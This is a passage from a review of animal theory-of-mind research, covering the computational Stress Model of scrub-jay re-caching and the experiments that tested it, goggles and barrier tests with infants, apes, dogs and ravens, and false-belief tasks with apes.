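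The model depends on the jay moving its worms during the caching session. Van der Vaart and colleagues write that if jays that re-cache a lot at recovery have not done this, "our whole explanation breaks down". Most published experiments did not report whether the birds had moved their worms while caching. Experimenters had also often removed worms from jays' trays without reporting whether the birds then re-cached more of what was left.

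The model predicts how many failed searches must come before re-caching. If memory fading is ignored, a simulated bird that has found one worm in a tray needs two failed searches before it will re-cache the next, and a bird that has found two worms needs four. The program cannot re-cache after an unbroken run of successes, so it could not account for a live jay that did.

The prediction about emptier trays separates the model most clearly from its rivals, because an experimenter can test it without a second bird. If a jay filled two trays in private, neither a wish to keep its food from a watcher nor a rule about the presence of other birds would give it a reason to treat them differently.

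The program is too limited to support a prediction about "any cause of stress". It has no general level of stress, so it can predict the effect of missing worms but not of a loud noise, for example. If jays did re-cache more after an experimenter took some of their worms, the result would also fit a theory of mind, since a jay that finds food missing may conclude that a thief knows where the rest is.

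### Marked peanuts in one tray

The test came from Clayton's Cambridge laboratory, where a member of the Groningen team had spent seven months, according to the science journalist Michael Balter. In January 2013, ten months after the model appeared, James Thom and Clayton published *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, which reports two experiments with the same eight hand-raised jays.

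In the marked-peanut experiment, each jay had one turn at hiding food, with its cage partner as the observer. Each turn had two fifteen-minute sessions, five minutes apart, with ten peanut halves in each. In one session the jay could see its partner through wire mesh, and in the other an opaque divider separated them. Thom and Clayton balanced the order of the sessions across the birds. The same tray stayed in the cage throughout, so peanuts from both sessions ended up side by side. To tell the peanuts apart, they pricked a pattern of dots into each half with a cocktail stick, an X for the watched session and a line for the private one.

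Later that day, each jay had ten minutes alone with this tray and a new one. The jays took a larger share of the watched peanuts than of the private ones for re-caching (t(7) = 2.22, p = 0.031), and they also re-cached a larger number of the watched ones (t(7) = 2.97, p = 0.010). Here t is the average difference between the two conditions divided by its standard error, and 7 is one less than the number of birds. Thom and Clayton used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, because earlier studies had found the effect. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, so the difference in the share taken would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference in the number re-cached would still pass.

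In the two-tray experiment, the simulated bird re-cached mainly from the watched tray because the program calculates a separate safety risk for each tray. With one tray, there is only one risk at any moment, and whether another bird saw the burial doesn't affect it. The simulated bird should therefore re-cache watched and private peanuts alike, but the live jays favoured the watched ones.

Thom and Clayton inferred this from the published description without running the program on their own design. The program might produce a small difference, because the risk rises and falls as the bird searches. If the bird visited the sites from the watched session in one stretch, it would find the emptied hollows and the watched peanuts at about the same time, when the risk was high. But little in the program would keep the two sessions apart. A burial 5 steps ago has an activation of 0.72 and one 25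 steps ago has 0.53, and the random noise is usually larger than that gap. The program is public, so anyone could test this.

The result also narrows the behavioural rules that could explain re-caching. A jay that moved food out of any tray it had filled with another bird present would have treated all the peanuts alike. The rule has to apply to individual hiding places, and the jay has to remember which ones it filled while another bird was watching.

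### Stolen peanuts

The theft experiment tested whether stress makes jays cache more when no other bird is involved. Each trial began with a "sham" session, in which the jay had a tray and an empty bowl for fifteen minutes. After a fifteen-minute break, it got a different tray and twenty peanuts to hide. Thom and Clayton then took the trays to another room and removed every peanut the jay had buried.

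Thirty-five minutes after the second session, the jay had ten minutes with forty new peanuts, an unused tray and one of its two earlier trays. In one trial this was the robbed tray, and in the other it was the sham tray, where the jay had never buried anything. If theft causes stress and stress causes caching, the jays should have buried more of the new peanuts when they got the robbed tray back.

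The jays buried about the same number of new peanuts in both trials (t(7) = −0.36, p = 0.730). The theft had been substantial, since they had hidden 13.7 peanuts on average and never fewer than six. No jay buried all forty new peanuts, so the supply did not limit them. Two birds buried more than 35 in both trials, but leaving them out did not change the result (t(5) = −0.32, p = 0.762). The jays also seem to have noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of their new caches in the robbed tray than in the sham tray (t(7) = 3.8, p = 0.007).

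Thom and Clayton argue that a real theft of this size should have a much stronger effect than the imagined theft in the model, where the bird has forgotten that it emptied a site. They conclude that caching and re-caching have at least partly different motives.

### How much the theft experiment refutes

The prediction was about re-caching, which the theft experiment could not measure because the experimenters had left nothing in the tray to re-cache. Thom and Clayton defend using new peanuts by arguing that the model treats caching and re-caching as products of one drive. This is fair, since van der Vaart and colleagues describe re-caching as a special case of the extra caching that stress causes. The modellers could reply that stress makes a jay move food it has just dug up but does not make it bury food from a bowl. They would then have to explain why stress has only this effect, and they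 could no longer appeal to a general urge to cache.

Thom and Clayton also checked whether company had made the jays cache more in the marked-peanut experiment. It had not, since the jays left about as many peanuts unburied in both sessions (t(7) = 0.47, p = 0.654). But this was a count of peanuts, not of how often a jay moved each one, and Thom and Clayton accept that stress might show only in repeated moves. In the program, stress adds only moves, because the number of caches is copied from the live birds. The experiment could have tested the prediction on which the whole model depends, but the count of moves needed to do so is missing.

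The theft experiment also produced a null result from eight birds. An experiment of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the birds' individual differences. In those units, the effect of company on the share of peanuts taken was 0.78, and the effect of theft was 0.13. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of theft extends roughly 0.84 on either side, so the data do not exclude an effect of 0.7, nearly as large as the effect of company. They do count against the very strong effect that Thom and Clayton say the model implies.

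Researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* also often pointed out that animals can fail to show an effect for many reasons. Amanda Seed, who studies animal cognition at the University of St Andrews, suggested to Balter that the jays may have noticed the theft too late for it to affect how much they cached, or may have spent their time looking for the missing peanuts. The first explanation is less likely because the jays avoided the robbed tray. The second remains possible because ten minutes is a short time and a bird can't cache while it is searching.

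Van der Vaart told Balter that the experiments had definitely shown re-caching to be less simple than it is in the model. She also objected that a session with no food to hide might have been as stressful as the theft. The objection is weak in the form Balter reports, because every trial included the sham session, and the two trials differed only in which tray the jay got back. A stronger version is that when the jay got the sham tray back, the tray with its own peanuts was missing, so it could not find its food then either. A better control would have returned the jay's own tray with the peanuts still in it.

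The marked peanuts are therefore stronger evidence against the model than the theft, although the paper's case against stress rests mainly on the theft. The modellers could repair the model by having the bird store how stressed it was at each burial. They had already suggested something similar for the experiment in which jays seemed to remember which observer had seen which tray. The repaired bird would re-cache the watched peanuts, but it would also have a record of which food it had buried in company, which the original model did not use.

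### The reply that never came

Van der Vaart's remarks to Balter seem to be the modellers' only direct reply in print. Her article with Hemelrijk on ways to make progress in the debate came out before the test. It is sometimes taken for a reply because the journal *Synthese* dates it 2014, but their colleague Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, already lists it as a 2012 publication. In the article, van der Vaart and Hemelrijk accept that existing experiments cannot conclusively demonstrate theory of mind in animals, but think it unproductive to dwell on this. They would rather ask how sophisticated an animal's social reasoning can be, whether or not it concerns unobservable mental states.

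Van der Vaart defended her doctoral thesis less than seven weeks after Thom and Clayton's paper appeared. The thesis's cautious conclusion about corvids does not depend on the Stress Model being right.

Verbrugge also wrote that the model's predictions were "currently being investigated in the lab", and Balter reported that both groups planned more work with real and virtual birds. No published experiment appears to have tested the other three predictions. Experimenters could test two of them just by recording more in the sessions they already run, namely how often the jay moves each item while caching and whether its searches had failed before it first re-cached. The choice of species matters, though, because when Legg and Clayton tested Eurasian jays in 2014, only two birds re-cached anything in a new place, too few to analyse. One did so after a dominant bird had watched it cache, and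 the other after caching in private.

### When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

Even if all four predictions had succeeded, a different mechanism might have produced the same results. For example, van Dalen's bachelor's thesis uses a modified version of the stress simulation in which the jays imagine themselves in the other bird's place, and they too behaved much like live jays. Emery and Clayton (2016) defend this idea in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, which discusses whether animals simulate other minds rather than theorise about them.

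This is an example of what modellers call model mimicry, in which models with different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. If a program's resemblance to live jays were enough to show that jays use the same mechanism, the two simulations together would show that jays both do and do not consider the watcher's point of view. A bachelor's thesis is weak evidence about jays, but this argument does not depend on the thesis's quality.

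More data does not necessarily remove the problem. Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner, in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, compared two simulated birds on 28 published experiments. Both birds have a component that bases actions on hunger and another that links each food to the place where the bird hid it. Voudouris explains in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* that they differ in how they decide where to cache. One keeps a list of past recoveries, with the place, its hunger at the time and what it found, and caches where the present situation resembles a past success. The other keeps no such list, but a successful recovery from a tray strengthens its preference for caching there, and an unsuccessful one weakens it. Only the first bird recalls particular events, yet both could account for the results of all 28 experiments.

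Two models that make the same predictions in one set of experiments may differ in another. With two trays, the original Stress Model and a model of a bird that imagines the watcher's view both predict more re-caching from the watched tray. With watched and private peanuts in a single tray, only the bird that imagines the watcher's view has a reason to re-cache more of the watched ones. If the modellers let the stressed bird remember how stressed it was at each burial, the two models make the same prediction again, and the experimenter needs another design to distinguish them, such as one in which a rival is present but cannot see the food.

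### What a wrong model is good for

The Stress Model is a sufficiency model, meaning it shows that a mechanism could produce a behaviour without showing that animals use it. Even if the model is wrong about jays, it can correct a mistake in the argument about them. The simulated bird reproduced the re-caching pattern from the two-tray experiment without remembering which tray the other bird had watched, so the experiment did not establish that jays have this memory, as it had seemed to. The marked peanuts are better evidence that they do, and Thom and Clayton used a single tray in an experiment designed to test the model.

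The model also drew attention to things that experimenters had not been reporting. Van der Vaart told Audubon that she hoped it would help biologists work out which variables to study. Thom and Clayton called this kind of modelling a powerful tool for generating testable hypotheses and asked for more of it. It is still a minority practice, and Voudouris, Cheke and Halina report in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* that 75 of 319 researchers surveyed in the field had used computational modelling. They give the Stress Model as an example of a new hypothesis with precise predictions for future study, but do not mention that Thom and Clayton had tested one of those predictions a decade earlier.

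Van der Vaart and colleagues had recommended their theory partly for its simplicity, and Thom and Clayton reply that if birds have different motives for caching and re-caching, the theory is less simple than it looked. Voudouris doubts that simplicity should decide between theories at all. He lists nine definitions of it from the literature on animal minds and shows that some contradict each other. He still thinks looking for simpler explanations is useful, because it leads researchers to hypotheses they would otherwise miss. On this view, van der Vaart and colleagues had good reason to look for an explanation that didn't require a theory of mind, but its simplicity was not a reason to believe it.

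## Can an animal's own experience of seeing show that it attributes seeing to others?

In the contests over hidden fruit, a subordinate chimpanzee could always see a barrier, a closed door or the direction of a rival's eyes, and a critic could explain its behaviour with a rule based on any of these cues. In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in which visible cues would not help. The animal would have to remember what it had seen, or failed to see, through the object that the other individual was now looking through. The design became known as the goggles test, and researchers have since adapted it for infants, apes and dogs.

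### The logic of the test

In Heyes's design, a chimpanzee learns to put on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for the colour of their rims. It can see through the blue pair but not through the red pair. For half of the animals, the colours are swapped. During this training, no chimpanzee sees anyone else wearing the goggles.

The chimpanzee then learns which of two trainers to trust. A third person hides food in one of four containers while one trainer stays in the room and the other waits outside. Both trainers then point to a container, but only the trainer who stayed points to the one with food. Once the chimpanzee reliably follows that trainer, the experimenters add occasional test trials in which both trainers stay, one in red goggles and one in blue. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in blue. Povinelli and Vonk later suggested a simpler version,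 in which the chimpanzee begs for food from one of two people wearing goggles.

A rule about visible cues should not help the chimpanzee, for these reasons:

1. The goggles hide the trainers' eyes, and both trainers behave in the same way. A rule about eyes, faces or the direction of the body therefore favours neither of them.
2. Only the colour of the rims differs. A general liking for blue cannot explain success across the whole group, because for half of the animals the blue goggles are the opaque ones.
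3. The chimpanzee has never seen what a person in red goggles does, so it cannot have learned from watching others that such people give bad advice.
4. On test trials the experimenters reward every choice or none, so the chimpanzee cannot learn during the test which colour pays.
5. All it has to go on is its own experience of seeing through one pair and not the other, which it must apply to somebody else.

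The last step is experience projection, the ability that Clayton's group credits to jays that have stolen food.

A chimpanzee could pass the test without understanding seeing, or fail it despite understanding. One that disliked wearing the opaque goggles might pass by avoiding anyone with rims of that colour. Heyes suggested replacing the goggles with coloured screens if this happened, and most later experimenters have used screens or other barriers. A chimpanzee that understands seeing might fail because it has forgotten which colour was opaque. When Kamawar and Olson tried a version with children, many who had passed other tests of theory of mind failed this one.

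### Infants with trick blindfolds

Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran the first successful version in 2008, with infants of eighteen months. Some infants learned that a blindfold blocked their view. Others had a trick blindfold that looked just as opaque but let them see through it when it was close to their eyes. Each infant then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards one of two toys. The researchers scored each of four trials 1 if the infant looked first at the same toy, −1 if it looked first at the other toy and 0 if it looked at neither, then added up the scores. Infants who had experienced the trick blindfold averaged 1.04, and the others averaged close to zero. Both groups saw the adult do the same thing, so the difference came from their earlier experience with the blindfolds.

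In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues used trick blindfolds in an eye-tracking experiment with infants of the same age. The infants watched an actor see a toy go into a box and then put on a blindfold. The toy was then taken away. Infants who knew the blindfold as opaque looked towards the box as if they expected her to search there, but those who knew the trick blindfold did not. Heyes proposed a simpler explanation. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold may have found the actor's blindfold less distracting, so they may have been more likely to notice the toy leaving and therefore had no reason to look at the box. A later study of apes checked for this by measuring where the apes looked while the object was being removed.

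### Chimpanzees with masks and boxes

Povinelli's own group tried the test on chimpanzees, using buckets with opaque or see-through visors in place of goggles. The chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see them. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) then ran two versions at a chimpanzee sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, with different results, in *The goggles experiment*.

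They modelled their first version on the infant study. Its masks looked like large hand mirrors, with either an opaque centre or a fly screen that looked opaque against a dark surface. Each of 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes watching an experimenter move one kind of mask in front of toys and fruit, then eight minutes the next day watching the other kind. After each session, the experimenter held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two toys for seven seconds. The mask always had an opaque centre at this point, so she could see nothing in either condition and could not give the chimpanzees unintended hints.

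The chimpanzees looked towards the same toy as the experimenter on about 60 per cent of trials, and towards the other toy on about 33 per cent, whichever mask they had experienced. When Karg and colleagues scored the first four trials as in the infant study, the average scores were 1.69 after the screen and 1.00 after the opaque mask. This difference is in the expected direction, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

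Karg and colleagues suggest that following another's gaze takes a chimpanzee little effort and may be too automatic to reflect any reasoning about what the other sees. An earlier experiment on zoo chimpanzees supports the idea that the chimpanzees tested with the mask overlooked it. The zoo chimpanzees followed a person's gaze on about 60 per cent of trials when she looked through a window, and on about 30 per cent when an opaque barrier stood half a metre from her face. Chimpanzees followed the masked experimenter's gaze on about 60 per cent of trials in both conditions.

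The other version was a stealing game. The experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee with a box of food on either side of her. If she saw the chimpanzee's hand in a box, she pulled the food away. In the critical condition, one box had an opaque lid and the other a fly-screen lid. When the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen but not through the opaque lid. When they were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. A coloured frame marked one of the lids. A chimpanzee that applied its own experience to her should steal from the box with the opaque lid.

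Eighteen chimpanzees made 24 choices in this condition, 24 with a transparent lid in place of the screen, and 24 in a control condition in which the experimenter had left the room. They favoured the opaque lid in the first two conditions, but not when the experimenter was away.

The chimpanzees had a small preference for the opaque lid, choosing it about 56 per cent of the time, or 13 or 14 times out of 24, where guessing would give 12. Ten of the eighteen scored above half in the screen condition, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. Comparing the screen condition with the control gave a p-value of 0.010, but this analysis treated all 72 choices by the same animal as independent, which probably overstates the evidence. A test with one score per animal still put the screen condition above chance (p = 0.036).

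The experimenter always let the chimpanzees keep food from under the opaque lid, so they could have learned to choose it during the test. They did no better in their second session than in their first, which counts against learning, though improvement would be hard to detect with an effect this small. They also did no better with the transparent lid, where they had nothing to remember. Together, the two versions give modest evidence that chimpanzees can use their own experience when food is at stake.

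### Apes watching a man behind a screen

With eye tracking, researchers can run the test without training the apes to make choices. For *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed a film to 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Beforehand, each ape spent about five minutes watching an experimenter move food and objects behind a cloth-covered frame on wheels. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes and a mesh that they could see through up close for the other 24. The two frames looked the same from a distance.

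All the apes then watched the same film. A man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then went behind the frame, and the costumed character moved the object to the other box, took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thought he could not see through the frame should have expected him to search the box where he last saw the object, while an ape that thought he had watched the object leave had no reason to expect him to search either box.

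The researchers measured how long each ape looked at each box during the reach. They subtracted the time on the other box from the time on the expected one, then divided by the total. An ape that looked at the expected box for two seconds and the other for one would score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Apes that knew the frame as opaque scored significantly above zero (p = 0.019), while those that knew it as see-through did not (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033).

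The film was identical for both groups, so no cue in it can explain the difference. Kano and colleagues checked whether Heyes's objection to the infant study applied, and found that the groups did not differ in their attention to the object's movements or to the frame.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the design. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, 13 from the opaque group and 17 from the see-through group. The researchers had assigned apes to the groups at random, but the comparison could still be biased if the apes that looked at neither box differed between the groups. The apes' first looks, which earlier studies had also used as a measure, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in human studies too. The finding would be stronger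 if another laboratory repeated it with total looking time chosen in advance as the measure.

### Ninety-two pet dogs

Dogs do well in many tests of what people can see. Huber and Lonardo describe a test of 171 dogs in which a barrier hid one forbidden treat from the owner while another treat was in the owner's view. About 64 per cent of the dogs ate the hidden treat first. But the dogs could see the barriers when they chose, so they could have followed a rule about lines of gaze.

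Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) removed that cue in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. They set up two wooden tunnels, one blue and one yellow, with a transparent screen in one and an opaque screen in the other. The dogs could inspect the screens beforehand but could not see them from where they stood during the test.

The researchers first checked that the dogs had learned which tunnel was which. An experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds with a knife on a board. A dog could see her only by looking through the transparent screen. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the test, 23 went to the correct tunnel first (p = 0.020). Five others never looked through the transparent screen and were not tested further.

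The experimenter then knelt where the dogs could see her and looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs looked first to the side she was facing on 60 per cent of trials, more often than chance. But whether the screen in that tunnel was transparent or opaque made no significant difference to where they looked or which bucket they approached. A test designed to detect similarity found that they divided their looking time in much the same way in both conditions, which is stronger evidence against an effect than a non-significant difference alone. The result could still have a mentalistic explanation, because the experimenter had put the buckets there herself. A dog might have followed her gaze because it thought she knew about the bucket behind the opaque screen.

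Another 60 dogs took part in a stealing version. The experimenter forbade them to eat two treats, one in front of each tunnel, and then either hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. From behind the curtain, she could see one treat through the transparent screen but not the other. Her presence made the dogs slower to steal, but they showed no preference for the treat she could not see, and their first choices did not differ significantly whether she was in the room or not (p = 0.773).

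These dogs may have had little reason to choose carefully, since nobody stopped them from eating both treats. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in view. If the dogs then avoided the treat she could see, a lack of motivation could not explain their failure when the screens were out of view. At present, the results fit the rule explanation well. The dogs take account of barriers they can see and remember which tunnel they themselves can look through, but they do not apply that memory to a person.

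### Ravens and the peephole

Working with Cameron Buckner, the philosopher who had argued that the two camps first need to agree on what representation means, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber dealt with the line of gaze differently in a 2016 experiment on ravens. The birds had no competitor to see, and therefore no eyes or head whose direction they could follow.

The ravens hid food in a room with a window into the room next door. When the window was open and another raven was watching, they hid their food more quickly and returned to it less often than when a cover blocked the window. Returning to hidden food can show a watcher where it is. The ravens also learned to look through a small peephole in the cover to see food that a person was hiding on the other side.

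In the test, the experimenters covered the window and played recordings of a raven from the empty room next door. When the peephole was open, the ravens hid their food much as they had when another raven was watching. When it was closed, they behaved as if unobserved, although the sounds were the same. Bugnyar and colleagues concluded that the ravens had used their own experience of looking through the peephole to infer that another bird might be watching through it.

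Like the goggles test, this experiment relies on what the animal has learned by looking, but it leaves different cues available. In a goggles test, the other individual is usually in view, and the two barriers look alike apart from an arbitrary colour. The ravens could not see a competitor, but they could see whether the peephole was open. They could have followed a rule such as "guard food when you hear a raven and there is an opening in the wall", which they might have learned at the open window and extended to a smaller hole.

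Testing ravens that had never looked through a peephole would help to separate these explanations. If they also guarded their food when the peephole was open, experience of looking through it would not be needed to explain the result. Povinelli and colleagues published a critique of the study in 2020. According to Lonardo and colleagues, it suggests that ravens may reason about objects, barriers and other birds, and how these are arranged in space, without reasoning about mental states.

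### What the animal learns from looking through a barrier

The main objection to the goggles test concerns the step from the animal's own experience to the other individual. The philosophers Robert Lurz and Kristin Andrews have raised versions of it, and Povinelli, who once endorsed the test, has joined the critics.

In one version, the animal learns a rule from what it could do while wearing the goggles. Suppose a chimpanzee in red goggles finds that it cannot pick up a grape or respond to a keeper's gestures. It might conclude that individuals in red goggles do not respond to things, and so beg from someone not wearing them. This is a rule about behaviour, but the chimpanzee learned it from its own behaviour. The design excludes only rules learned by watching others.

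The objection works better against goggles than against the barriers researchers have used with apes. Kano's apes only had to watch objects pass behind the frame. Both kinds of cloth would have stopped an ape from reaching the objects, so "I could not reach past this" would apply equally to both, but only one group could still follow the objects with their eyes.

Another version starts from that difference. The ape may learn, as a fact about the cloth, that the opaque one blocks lines of sight and the mesh one does not, and then apply the rule it already has about other individuals and lines of gaze. Kano and colleagues say the rule would have to be that others search for a thing in the last place to which they had a line of sight, unless a barrier with a learned blocking property was in the way. An ape that followed this rule would pass the test without any idea that seeing is a state of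 mind.

The psychologist Gergely Csibra made a similar point in his reply to Heyes's 1998 paper, using the example of a camera. A person can work out what a camera will record from where it points and what is in front of it, without thinking that the camera has a mind. Csibra argued that an animal has a mental concept of seeing only if it understands that seeing leaves the viewer with a representation of what it saw. Heyes accepted part of this, replying that success would show that chimpanzees understand seeing as a connection between a viewer and a thing, but not that they understand beliefs.

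Meltzoff and Brooks answer that being see-through, unlike an ordinary physical property such as weight, depends on the viewer's position. A mesh is see-through only from a certain position, and the animal learns this by looking. It must then apply what it learned about its own vision to another individual. Karg and colleagues add that both lids in the stealing game looked opaque to the chimpanzees when they chose. To use a line of sight, the chimpanzees had to imagine one passing through a lid that looked solid to them, possibly by considering how the lid looked from the experimenter's side.

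The reply is convincing against rules that link a visible cue directly to a behaviour, but it does not answer Csibra's objection. Such rules cannot explain why Kano's two groups of apes saw the same cues and behaved differently. But a person can learn that a window is clean by looking through it, and then predict what a camera behind it will record. That prediction relies on the person's own seeing but is not about anyone's experience. The goggles test can show that an animal uses its own seeing to predict what others will do, but not whether it thinks of others as having the same experience.

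### Tests designed to meet the objections

Heyes revised her proposal after other researchers commented on it. She recommended swapping the rim colours on some trials, to check that the animals were using them, and adding a group that had never worn the goggles. She also suggested a parallel test with tools to help explain failures. A chimpanzee would discover for itself which of two tools opens a tin, and then choose between trainers who held one tool each. If it passed this test but failed the one with goggles, its failure would be less likely to come from a general difficulty with applying its own experience to others.

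Krupenye and Call report that apes will move round to the front of someone before they begin to gesture. In 2018, Lurz, Carla Krachun and colleagues used a mirror to separate seeing from a direct line of gaze. A person turned her head away from a chimpanzee, so that she had no direct view of it. The chimpanzees made more visual gestures when she could see them in a mirror than when she could not see them at all. A rule based only on direct lines of gaze does not predict this.

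But light follows the same path in both directions, so whenever the person could see the chimpanzee's eyes in the mirror, the chimpanzee could see hers. An animal that gestures whenever it sees a pair of eyes, directly or in reflection, would behave the same way. This explanation fails for Karg's stealing game, because the experimenter could see through the closed screen and the chimpanzee could not. A critic therefore needs a separate rule to explain each result.

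Neither experiment tests whether the subject understands how things look to the other individual, which Lurz considers the better question. In 2016 Karg's group tested this with chimpanzees and six-year-old children. The subject could see that two sticks of food were the same size, but one looked bigger to its competitor. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, and the subject then chose without knowing which stick was gone. A subject that understood how the sticks looked to the competitor should have chosen the smaller-looking one, because it was more likely to be left.

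Both the children and the chimpanzees chose the stick that looked smaller to the competitor more often in the game than in a control without a competitor. The children chose at random in the control, so their preference in the game showed that they had considered the competitor's view. The chimpanzees preferred the other stick in the control. They could therefore have done well in the game by assuming that the competitor shared their own preference, without considering how the sticks looked to it. In a follow-up in which the chimpanzees had no preference in the control, they chose at random in the game too.

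## Is there something between a behavioural rule and a full theory of mind?

Primates predict another individual's behaviour fairly well when it has seen what they have seen, and much worse when it has missed something. For example, if a rhesus monkey watches a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes, it looks longer when the person then reaches into the wrong box, as if it had expected the right one. If the fruit changes boxes while the person cannot see it, the monkey looks for about the same time whichever box the person chooses.

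Neither standard explanation predicts that a monkey would have no expectation. A monkey with a full theory of mind should expect the person to go to the old box, where he wrongly believes the fruit to be. So should a monkey that follows the rule "people search where they last saw a thing". Several researchers have proposed capacities that lie between the two. However, in experiments, apes sometimes do seem to expect a mistaken person to act on the mistake.

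### Apes watching a mistaken man

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a method from infant research, recording where apes looked while they watched short films. In one film, a person in a gorilla suit, "King Kong", hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. In the other, King Kong stole a stone from the man and hid it in one of two boxes. Each ape first saw two scenes in which the man watched the hiding and then searched in the right place.

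The test scene had two versions. In one, the man left the room after seeing King Kong choose a hiding place and then switch to another. In the other, he left before the switch. In both versions, King Kong then went away, taking the stone with him in the second film. The man came back and approached the two hiding places along the middle, and the film ended before he chose. Based on what he had seen, he should have gone to the second hiding place in the first version and to the first in the other, so an ape that always looked at the first or always looked at the last would not pass both. Simply expecting him to be wrong would not help an ape either, because both places were now empty.

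In the haystack film, 30 of 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he should have expected to find King Kong (p = 0.098). In the box film, 22 of 30 apes looked at a box, and 17 looked first at the expected one (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that saw both films, the preference for the expected location was clear (p = 0.001).

Krupenye and colleagues concluded that apes have at least an implicit understanding of false belief. They acknowledged that apes following the rule "people search where they last saw a thing" would produce the same result. They doubted this explanation because no single rule of this kind explains the other evidence on apes, including tests with see-through and opaque barriers. In *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, Bugnyar (2017) found this argument intuitive but thought it should count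 as a working hypothesis until someone tested it against the alternatives.

### A green shirt and a green semicircle

In *Apes Submentalise*, Heyes suggests that general processes of attention and memory, without even a rule about people, guided the apes' eyes. She calls this submentalising. The man wore a striking green shirt. When the shirt reappeared, it may have reminded the apes of where the stone had been when they last saw green. Alternatively, the arrangement of green shape, boxes and stone just before the man left may have primed the apes to look at one box when the green shape returned. Human adults learn such associations between layouts and locations without trying.

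Either process predicts the correct box in both versions of the scene, because the stone was in the same place when the green shirt left as when the man last saw it. Eye tracking had shown that the apes followed the stone's movements while the man was away. Heyes accepted this but replied that it shows what an ape takes in, not what it will later remember. She again recommended an inanimate control, a film with coloured shapes in place of the actors.

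Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) made that film for *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, replacing the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. The apes followed the key events closely, but only 22 of 43 looked at either box at the end, compared with 22 of 30 in the original. Of the 22 that looked at a box in the new film, 14 looked first at the one that corresponded to the man's false belief (p = 0.28). The researchers concluded that the kind of cueing Heyes described is not enough to explain the original result.

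The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The preference was significant with people (17 of 22) but not with shapes (14 of 22), yet comparing the two proportions directly, as if they came from separate groups of apes, gives a p-value of about 0.5. Two other results from the control film favour the researchers' reading. The apes' total looking times showed no preference (p = 0.57), and fewer apes looked at all. But fewer might have looked because shapes are less interesting than a man chasing a gorilla.

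An earlier control supports the researchers better. In *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which apes saw a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, the apes looked ahead to the object the hand had been reaching for. When a mechanical claw replaced the hand, they looked at both objects equally. This shows that apes treat agents differently from moving machinery, but the experiment tested goals, so it doesn't show that they follow an agent's false belief.

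### Helping a mistaken man

Researchers can interpret a glance in many ways, so an action would be better evidence. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes by sliding a bolt. An experimenter put an object in one box, and an assistant later moved it to the other and locked both. The experimenter then tugged at the first box, which was now empty, made a helpless gesture and pushed both boxes within the ape's reach.

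A man tugged at a locked box after the object inside had been moved to another box. What he wanted depended on what he believed. If he had been out of the room during the move, he presumably wanted the object, and the ape could help by unlocking the other box. If he had watched the move, he knew the box he was tugging was empty and must have wanted it open for some other reason. An assistant gave the ape a grape whichever box it unlocked.

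Apes unlocked the box with the object on 76.5 per cent of trials when the experimenter had not seen the object moved, and on 53.1 per cent, close to chance, when he had (p = 0.015). In the second condition they should have favoured the empty box, as infants of eighteen months do, but they chose at random, like infants of sixteen months. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to understand why someone would want to open an empty box.

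The apes might also have reasoned that a man who does not know where his object is must be looking for it, which requires an understanding of ignorance but not of false belief. The researchers tested this with 29 of the same apes. In a new condition, the experimenter handed the object to the assistant and left before she put it anywhere. When he came back and tugged at the empty box, the apes chose at random, unlocking the box with the object 50.1 per cent of the time. In a repeat of the false-belief condition, they did so 72.0 per cent of the time (p = 0.027).

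The control excludes a rule about ignorance but not the rule about last sightings. The false-belief condition was the only one in which the experimenter tugged at the box where he had last seen the object. An ape that expects people to search where they last saw things could infer from the tugging that he wanted the object. In the other conditions the tugging did not fit such a search, so the ape would have had to guess. Tomasello, who worked on both studies, argued in 2018 that apes could succeed in them by tracking what a person has seen, without comparing that person's view with reality.

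### Accounts in between

In 2016 the psychologists Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that primates form "awareness relations", which link another individual to information the primate itself takes to be true, such as where a piece of fruit is. The relation is either on or off. While it is on, the primate expects the other individual to act on the information. If the fruit moves while the other cannot see it, the relation turns off, and the primate has no expectation about what the other will do. The primate does not represent the other as ignorant or mistaken, because that would require representing something beyond the link itself.

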